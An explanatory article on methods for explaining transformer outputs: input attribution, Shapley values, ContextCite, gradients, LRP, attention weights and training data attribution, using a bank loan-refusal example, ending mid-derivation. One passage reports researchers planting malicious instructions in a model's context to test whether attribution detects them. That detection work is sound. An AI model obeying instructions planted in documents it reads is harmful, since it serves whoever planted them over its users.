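# Explaining the outputs of transformer-based generative models: what current methods can show, and how to set explanation requirements by risk

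## What does it mean to explain the output of a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new material, such as text, images or code, in response to a request. Most models that write text, including those behind chatbots, use a design called the transformer. Explaining an output means saying why the model produced that output rather than another. An engineer might want an explanation in order to fix a fault. Someone refused a loan by a bank might want one to appeal the decision or make a stronger application next time.

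Explanation is hard partly because a large transformer computes each output from billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. It is also hard because "why did it write that?" can mean several different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless to someone who meant another.

### How a transformer writes text

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces, all from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. A decoder, which is ordinary software, picks one token and adds it to the end of the context, and the computation runs again. A one-page letter takes several hundred rounds. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes this loop,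 in which the model takes its own earlier output as further input.

Every token position has a vector (a list of numbers), which the transformer revises layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each position gets three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a three-word context, "refund order please", with made-up vectors. The last position has 44.0% of its weight on "order", 30.9% on "refund" and 25.1% on itself. A real model repeats this process many times in every layer, with other operations in between, so no single set of attention weights measures how much a word influenced the answer. The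 numbers that produce the queries, keys, values and final scores are the model's parameters, which engineers also call weights, although they are different from attention weights. Training sets the parameters, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a score $z_i$ for token $i$ and a setting $T$, the temperature, it is

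$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of $T = 1$, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45.3%. The decoder can either always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). At $T = 1$, a sampling decoder will deny the same request about once in fifty runs, and nothing in the request explains the difference.

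Even at a temperature of zero, where most software switches to greedy decoding, the same input can produce different outputs. Computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how many requests the server is handling together in a batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same text through a small open model alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, and in all 62 the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Even rare changes matter during generation, because a changed token becomes part of the input to everything after it. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token before the researchers applied their remedy, though a different token does not necessarily mean a different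 final answer.

A customer of a hosted model cannot control the batch. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes most of the inconsistency of hosted models to varying server load. Providers also change the software behind a service without notice, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out to researchers trying to repeat experiments.

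### Where the content of an answer comes from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters over a vast collection of text to make it better at predicting the next token. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, compares the size of these collections to that of the internet. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters further, using a smaller, chosen set of data such as example conversations or a bank's past credit files.

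Documents in the prompt are a different kind of source because anyone with the prompt can read one, delete it and run the model again. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software searches a collection and places passages that seem relevant in the context for the model to answer from. A page from the pretraining data can't be tested this way, because it slightly changed billions of parameters that countless other pages also changed, and the model contains no record linking an output back to it. A single sentence of output can also draw on all of these sources at once.

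Retrieval is another reason answers can vary. If a later search returns different passages, the model receives a different input even though the user typed the same question. Hydari and Iqbal advise storing the full context as the model received it, because without it nobody can repeat the run, let alone explain it.

### One refusal, several questions

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model reads an applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit report, then writes a short assessment recommending refusal, and the applicant asks why.

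A loan applicant who asks why a model judged her file risky may want to know which part of the file mattered, such as a run of overdrafts in March. Input attribution addresses this question by scoring parts of the prompt or the supplied documents by how much each contributed to the output. A compliance officer who suspects that the model has learned a prejudice will care more about which training examples taught it to treat such a file as risky, which calls for training data attribution. An engineer may want to know the internal steps, for instance whether the model calculated a ratio of debt to income at all or relied on the applicant's postcode instead.

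We can also ask what the bank's lending policy was, who decided to use a model, and what a loan officer does with the model's recommendation. The answers are in the bank's own records, so studying the model won't reveal them.

She may also want to know what would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it can leave out the factor that mattered most. The overdrafts may have been the main reason for the refusal, even though a higher income would have made up for them.

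Others have sorted the questions differently. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's post, separates explanations of the process, the model's design, the data, the model's inner mechanism and the rationale, meaning the main factors behind a decision. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists six types for organisations to combine according to the decision and the audience. Debevoise argues that a refused mortgage applicant needs the rationale, not the mechanism, and that a human loan officer could not supply the mechanism either, because she doesn't know exactly how much her view of the economy affected her decision. That seems right about the form the explanation should take, but it leaves open whether the factors in the refusal letter actually drove the recommendation. Most of the difficulty with language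 models lies in establishing this.

"The output" can mean a single word or the whole text, and an explanation should specify which. When the model writes "refuse", its input includes the paragraph it has already written about irregular income. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a score for the model's own earlier words as an answer to a question about the prompt. In his test on 120 general-knowledge questions, the model's own words received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question received 25%. Both figures can be correct, but an analyst who concludes that "refuse" came mainly from the preceding paragraph has explained only the last word of the assessment. The applicant wants to know what in her file led to that paragraph.

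Sampling further complicates explanation. If the model recommends refusal in 60 out of 100 runs on the same file, we may be able to explain why refusal was likely, but only the random draw explains why a particular run ended in refusal rather than approval. An honest reply to the applicant would have to mention this element of chance, but a bank that has run the file only once doesn't know that the recommendation varies.

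### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whichever question someone asks, the answer can be flawed in a way that readers can't detect from the text alone. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

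Suppose the bank's letter gives irregular income as the reason for refusing a loan, but the model would have rejected the same application with a steady income because of the postcode. The letter is plausible, since irregular income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but it is unfaithful. The applicant may spend a year steadying her income only for the bank to refuse her again. An explanation can also be faithful but unusable, as a complete listing of the model's internal arithmetic would be. Nor does a faithful explanation mean that the decision was good. A faithful account of a discriminatory refusal would be very useful to the bank, even though it would be embarrassing to send.

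Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that has a second component for writing explanations, which its developers train on explanations written by people. The component learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties the text to the cause of the decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending. Readers can't judge faithfulness for themselves, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation, so faithfulness needs separate tests.

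They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so for some inputs it will misdescribe what the model did. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input.

A local explanation concerns one output, such as a bank's refusal of one application, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across applications. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators mostly want global ones. Neither can replace the other. Income may be the most important factor overall but have played no part in a particular refusal. Similarly, each refusal may come with an acceptable reason even though the model refuses one group of applicants far more often than another, which only the pattern across applications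 would show.

The other distinction is between models that are interpretable by design and models that are explained afterwards. In a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules, one can follow the path that an application took. A transformer has no such path, so analysts use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method or model accounts for the output after the model has produced it. Interpretability by design does not guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call it a claim that needs checking like any other, and their example is attention, which some researchers had taken for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with five hundred branches is too large to read in practice.

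### Two words with swapped meanings

Official documents mostly use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability", but they disagree on which is which. In a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability to mean why a model produced an output, and interpretability to mean how it arrived there through its inner workings. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, roughly reverses these definitions. It uses explainability for how the system made a decision, and interpretability for why it did so and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not include meaning to the user in either term, and they acknowledge the clash with NIST in a footnote. They also quote the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which defines explainability as how far people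 can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. By the paper's own definitions, that would be interpretability. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

If a bank's contract requires "explainability" in NIST's sense, the supplier could meet the requirement by describing the model's mechanism, without explaining why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant. The bank can avoid this problem by specifying which question an explanation must answer and who must be able to understand the answer.

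### What each kind of explanation needs

How much someone can learn about how a model produced an output depends on their access to the model and its training data. The lowest level of access allows them only to send prompts and read replies. The next level adds token probabilities, and the one above that adds the model's weights, which let an analyst record and alter the internal computation. Access to training data is separate, because a developer can publish a model's weights and keep the data private. A customer of a closed commercial model, whose provider keeps the weights private, has roughly the following access.

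| Question about the refusal | Access it needs | Customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the file mattered? | Text, to rerun the model on altered files; probabilities or weights for finer methods | Yes, by reruns; probabilities for some models only |
| What would have changed the result? | Text | Yes |
| Which training data mattered? | The training data, and usually the weights | No, except limited tests with fine-tuning data of its own |
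| Which internal steps led to it? | Weights | No |
| What was the bank's policy? | The bank's records | Yes |

Token probabilities may not be available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports an error message that reasoning models do not support them. (A reasoning model writes intermediate text, its chain of thought, before the final answer.) In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but an empty list after requesting output in a fixed data format. A bank that wants an "approve" or "refuse" field would probably request that format. These are users' reports on particular versions, and availability varies by model, so a bank has to check the model it buys.

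Besides data, a provider may withhold information about the model itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that suppliers can be reluctant to explain how their models work or how they trained them, and that few financial firms can afford to build their own. They cite a British survey in which half the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Providers may also limit control over sampling. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, tells customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

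The remaining option for a bank with only text access is to run the same file many times and count the refusals, then change one item and count again. This method is sound but imprecise. With a refusal rate around 60%, a hundred runs of each version leave a standard error of about seven percentage points on the difference, so the bank could not distinguish a five-point change in the refusal rate from chance.

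## Which parts of the input produced this output?

A bank with only text access to a model can do a form of input attribution by changing one item in a file and rerunning the model. Other methods exist mainly because reruns are slow and changing one item at a time can mislead. All of them score each part of the input, which may be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Scores from different methods look similar, but they let the bank predict different things.

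### Removing one part at a time

Leave-one-out ablation deletes one part of the input, runs the model again and records the difference. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for an output given the whole input $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$, then

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A part's score is usually the drop in the probability of the original output, or in the logarithm of that probability, when the part is removed. Suppose the model recommends refusal with a probability of 0.8 on the full file and 0.5 without the March bank statement. The bank statement scores 0.3. If deleting the payslip raises the probability of refusal to 0.9, the payslip scores −0.1, meaning it counted in the applicant's favour.

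*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as the benchmark for faster methods because each score is the result of an actual intervention. Leave-one-out needs one extra run for each part, so a file of 200 sentences takes 201 runs. If a bank can't get probabilities and instead counts refusals over 100 runs of each version, it would need 20,100 runs. That might be acceptable for one disputed loan but not for every application.

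The result also depends on what "removing" means. Deleting a payslip shows what the model would do with an incomplete application, which may itself be a reason for refusal, and not what it would do with a better payslip. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with sentences. A text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If we delete the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. An analyst can instead replace the payslip with a placeholder or change a figure on it, but each choice tests something slightly different. Changing the figure is usually closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

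### Two documents with the same fact

Leave-one-out has a worse problem when two documents contain the same information. Suppose the applicant's credit report and bank statement both show the same unpaid loan, and the model writes that she has one. The probability of that sentence is 0.1 with neither document in the prompt and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting either document alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores 0, even though deleting both would cut the probability to 0.1.

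Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoid this result. We add the documents to the prompt one at a time, note how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and average over every possible order. If the credit report comes first, it adds 0.8 and the bank statement adds nothing. In the other order, the statement adds 0.8 and the report adds nothing. Each document therefore gets 0.4, and the scores add up to the total change of 0.8, as Shapley values always do. For a set $N$ of $d$ parts, the formula is

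$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ is the set of parts already present when part $i$ arrives, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those parts come first.

A score of 0.4 looks more sensible than 0, but it isn't the effect of anything the bank could do. No deletion in the example changes the probability by 0.4. The same score also arises in quite different situations:

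| How the documents combine | Neither | Report only | Statement only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each adds something | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both are necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Suppose the applicant proves that the entry on her credit report belongs to someone else, and the bank deletes it. If either document alone is enough, the model will still write that she has an unpaid loan, as the leave-one-out score of 0 correctly predicts. If both are necessary, the sentence will almost certainly disappear. The Shapley value is 0.4 in both cases, so it can't help the bank predict which will happen. But a compliance officer who ruled out both documents as reasons because they scored 0 would miss that the unpaid loan was a reason. With only two documents, the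 bank can run the model on all four combinations and report the four probabilities. With a longer file, it can group the passages that state the same fact and delete the group.

Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of parts, which means 1,024 runs for ten documents and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents. According to the paper, the computation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and one step in the method assumes that documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025), which credits the sources behind a generative search engine's answer, replaces the repeated runs with a language model that scores the sources as part of the calculation. It uses the full Shapley calculation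 as its reference for quality. The shortcut may save a lot of computing, but the results depend on how well a second model scores the sources.

### Fitting a simple formula to random deletions

A cheaper approach is to try a random selection of combinations and fit a formula to the results. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this for classifiers. The analyst deletes random sets of parts, records the model's score each time, and fits a linear formula with one weight for each part. The weights are the attribution scores. If $v_j$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts version $j$ kept, the fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

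$$\sum_j \pi(v_j)\Bigl(f(v_j) - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The factor $\pi$ makes versions close to the original input count for more. The last term, called the LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few parts of the input.

Kernel SHAP is the same procedure with a different $\pi$, chosen so that the weights estimate Shapley values:

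$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

Here $|v|$ is the number of parts kept. With ten parts, a version that keeps one or nine of them counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five.

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts the idea to text that a language model has already written. The analyst splits the supplied context into sentences and makes altered copies, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. For each copy, the model computes the probability $p$ of the original answer instead of generating a new one. The analyst converts $p$ to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model fits an unbounded quantity better than one confined between 0 and 1. The analyst then fits a LASSO regression, weighting all copies equally, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

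In one example, 32 altered copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 98. ContextCite can use fewer because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of copies it needs grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), by the same first author, makes the same case for sparse fitting when scoring individual tokens. But ContextCite predicted the effect of deletions less well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, possibly because an answer depends on more words than sentences and the words depend more on each other.

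The researchers tested the method on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell when they removed the sentences that scored highest for it, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similar wording. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This could help a bank find instructions that an applicant has hidden in a PDF.

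Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when several sources contain the same information, as the two documents about the unpaid loan do. If we fit the formula to all four combinations of these documents, without the LASSO term, it predicts probabilities of 25% with neither document, 75% with one and 96% with both. The true figures are 10%, 90% and 90%. Someone relying on the scores would expect deleting one of the two documents to lower the probability by 21 percentage points, but it stays at 90%. The researchers suggest keeping back a few altered copies and checking the formula's predictions against them. This takes little computation, and a bank ought to do it for every explanation it intends to rely on.

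A sentence can also support an answer and still score close to zero if the model already learned the fact in training. That score is correct, because ContextCite identifies what caused a statement, not evidence that it is true, but it will confuse readers who expect something like the citations that models write themselves.

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer. Access is a larger obstacle, because the method needs the probability of a fixed text under each altered prompt. It therefore can't generally be used through an interface that gives probabilities only for text the model has just generated. A bank could still use such an interface if the output it wants to explain is a single token, such as "refuse" in a form field.

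### Gradients and relevance propagation

Someone with the model's weights can avoid most of the reruns by using gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output score changes with a very slight change to the input. One ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, give a gradient for every token. Analysts often multiply each token's gradient by its input to estimate the token's contribution.

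Gradients have the same problem as leave-one-out. We can represent the presence of the credit report by $a$ and the bank statement by $b$, each varying continuously from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula $f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b - ab)$ reproduces the four probabilities in the example. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, changing either one slightly has no effect on $f$, so both gradients are zero.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline $x_0$ to the real input $x$:

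$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If we turn both dials up together, the slope for each document falls steadily from 0.8 to 0, and its average is 0.4, the same as the Shapley value. The scores also add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, a property called completeness. Words in real text can't be turned up gradually, so the software gradually changes the tokens' vectors from the baseline to their actual values. The vectors in between don't correspond to actual words. Each step along the path takes another forward and backward pass.

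Completeness can fail in practice. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and its choice can change abruptly along the path. Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should account for in one such model. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced it to 17% at 200 steps. The ranking of the tokens was still useful, since deleting them in order of score did better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the output tokens he examined. An analyst could use the scores to decide which passages to look at first, but should check the sum before telling anyone that the overdrafts account for 40% of the decision.

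Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and divides it among the model's components layer by layer, back to the input. The total stays the same throughout. In an ordinary layer, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, $z_{ij}$, the input's value times the weight on the connection:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

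The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, so it needs only a single backward pass.

Attention complicates LRP because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them, whereas CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. Early implementations of LRP for transformers left out the layers between the attention steps, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

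You and colleagues illustrate a problem with equal splitting using 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. A bank would struggle to defend a reason for refusal that depended on the order of multiplication in the code. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in either order, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. In tests on film reviews with BERT, an older transformer, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP had done better on other deletion tests.

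### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest scores to get, because the model already computes them. Researchers used to present them as heat maps of the words that mattered, often without testing whether those words did. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes text word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

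Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. The researchers could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, they moved the model's attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

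Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. Even when a search found alternative weights that preserved the prediction, those weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test. The two papers can be reconciled. Finding other weights that give the same prediction shows that a heat map isn't the only possible account of it, which is a good reason not to present the map as *the* reason, but the map might still contain useful information. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) made a more practical suggestion, which was to use methods designed for scoring input words faithfully when that is the aim.

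Both 2019 papers studied recurrent networks, so their findings may not hold for transformers, which have many layers of attention. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices, but You et al. object that it ignores everything else the model computes, including the values that attention moves around. In ContextCite's tests, attention weights averaged over the whole model did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attention may therefore be a decent guide for a particular model, but the only way to find out is to run deletions, and those results can serve as the explanation instead.

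### How far the methods disagree, and what they cost

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on short biographies that a model had written from a list of facts. LIME's top-ranked fact was among the two highest-scoring facts under leave-one-out 76% of the time, compared with 49% for a method that averages gradients, 43% for attention in the last layer, 25% for gradient times input and 12% for attention rollout. LIME and leave-one-out both work by deletion, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But a bank that chose its method by convenience could easily give the applicant a different reason.

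| Method | Computation for an input with $d$ parts | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $d + 1$ runs | Probabilities, or text with many repeats |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ runs | Probabilities, or text with many repeats |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | As many runs as the analyst chooses | Probabilities, or text with many repeats |
| ContextCite | 32 runs in its main tests | Probability of a fixed answer |
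| Gradient, LRP | One forward and one backward pass | Weights |
| Integrated Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per step | Weights |
| Attention weights | One run | Weights |

For closed models, Rezaee and colleagues propose training a small separate model on a collection of prompts and responses to learn which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. A second network then picks out the influential prompt sentences without further calls to the closed model. With GPT-4o-Mini as the closed model, the network's top choice was among Gemini-2.5-Flash's top choices 75% of the time. Agreement with another model's choices measures plausibility, so the researchers use separate deletion tests for faithfulness. They describe their method as observational, not causal. If the bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode but wrote about her income, this method would probably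 point to the income, because it matches sentences by how well they go together.

### Which question a score answers

So far we have assumed that we know which output we are explaining, but this is less simple when a model's own words become part of its input. Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which he calls an attribution contract: the model score to explain (such as a probability or its logarithm), what to hold fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

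In his example, a model is prompted to translate "The dog is black" into French and outputs "Le chien est noir". He applies Integrated Gradients to the word "noir". When he scores all the earlier text, "Le chien est" gets most of the attribution, because those words make an adjective likely to come next. When he holds the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, "black" gets most of it. He can also explain the whole French sentence instead of its last word, which gives a third set of scores. All three sets are correct, but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the scores for the prompt alone. Concluding from the first set that the English sentence hardly mattered would be the self-attribution fallacy.

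In his test on 120 questions, the question and the model's own words together received only 54% of the attribution. Another 10% went to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, much of it to a marker at the very start of the text that receives attention although it has no content. An explanation that omitted these tokens would look tidier but hide over a third of the attribution.

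Deleting the model's own words from the chart doesn't fix the problem, because they also affect the ranking of the prompt tokens. When Nguyen held those words fixed, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared only slightly more than half of their top five tokens. Even the rankings for the probability and its logarithm had a correlation of just 0.47, because the two measures give different weight to different stretches of the path along which Integrated Gradients adds up slopes. The answers he tested were at most 16 tokens long and came from one small model, so the exact shares won't apply to a page-long loan assessment, where the model's own words would probably get a larger share.

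The choice of which text to score also affects what an engineer tries to repair. If a summary contains an invented fact, scores that include the model's own words may suggest a fault in how it continues its own text, while scores for the source document may point to a passage it processed incorrectly.

### Tracing influence through the model's own words

Holding the model's earlier words fixed can hide the input's indirect effects. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, even though the context gives the year of birth, because the model can calculate the age from the sentence it has just written. Similarly, in a loan assessment, the overdrafts lead to a paragraph about irregular income, and that paragraph leads to "refuse". If we hold the paragraph fixed, we measure only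 the overdrafts' direct effect on the last word, which may be close to zero.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover the indirect influence with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). They use an existing attribution method to score how much all the earlier text, both prompt and output, influenced each piece of output. They then set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to one. These scores become the links in a graph whose points are words or sentences. Other researchers use the term "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph, drawn from a model's internal features.

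Suppose the paragraph about irregular income gets 0.8 of its influence from the overdrafts and 0.2 from the payslip. The word "refuse" gets 0.6 from that paragraph, 0.3 directly from the payslip and 0.1 directly from the overdrafts. Looking only at direct influence, the payslip seems three times as important as the overdrafts. CAGE adds the indirect routes, which gives the overdrafts $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ and the payslip $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$. For a whole text, with the scaled scores in a matrix $A$ and $I$ as the identity matrix, the total influence along all routes is

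$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The researchers compared CAGE with direct attribution, using five underlying methods and small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Their headline result is an average improvement of 40%, and a maximum of 134%, in attribution coverage on school maths problems. Coverage is the proportion of the sentences needed to solve a problem that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. An explanation therefore scores well if it credits the sentences a model ought to use in roughly equal amounts, even if the model reached its answer by some other route.

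Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, so the gains they show are more convincing than the headline figure, though smaller. The researchers removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE improved on direct attribution by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets, one requiring the model to list facts from the prompt and the other to answer questions in several steps. It did best in every comparison reported for the maths problems and for the larger models on the other two datasets.

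Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative influences that pass through several links make the totals unstable. This would be a serious drawback for a bank. A payslip that made refusal less likely would score zero, as if the model had ignored it, and the applicant could reasonably complain that nobody had considered her salary.

The bank could instead go back to changing the file and counting refusals, as long as the model writes a new assessment each time. This measures the combined direct and indirect influence of the overdrafts and shows whether they make refusal more or less likely. Nguyen is right that generating new text answers a different question from scoring the original text, but it is the question closest to the one the applicant asked. The method doesn't show how the overdrafts led to refusal, which an engineer would want to know but the applicant probably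 wouldn't.

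## Which training examples produced this output?

Editing an applicant's file can show that the model treats overdrafts as grounds for refusal, but not which training examples taught it to do so. Suppose the bank fine-tuned the model on 20,000 past credit files. Its compliance officer suspects that 400 of them, all decided by one loan officer who was biased against certain postcodes, taught the model the same bias. Training data attribution would score every file by how much it contributed to the refusal, so the compliance officer could read the highest-scoring files first.

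Most researchers define that contribution as a counterfactual effect, the change in the output if the developers had trained the model without this example. This is leave-one-out again, with training examples in place of parts of the prompt, but each answer now requires a training run. One retraining per example wouldn't be enough, because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data can give slightly different models. To measure the effects of just 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, *LoRIF* (2026) uses 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 random seeds, the total includes one run on all the data and 50 runs that each leave out one example.

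### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, replace retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation in full. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, z_i)$$

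The loss $L$ is a penalty for predicting badly. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to one example, $z$. At the new minimum, the slopes must still cancel out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon, z_i) + \varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon, z) = 0$$

If $\varepsilon$ changes, the parameters have to move to keep this total at zero. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves, since a short step is enough in a steep-sided valley. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, records the curvature. Differentiating the equation at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

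$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

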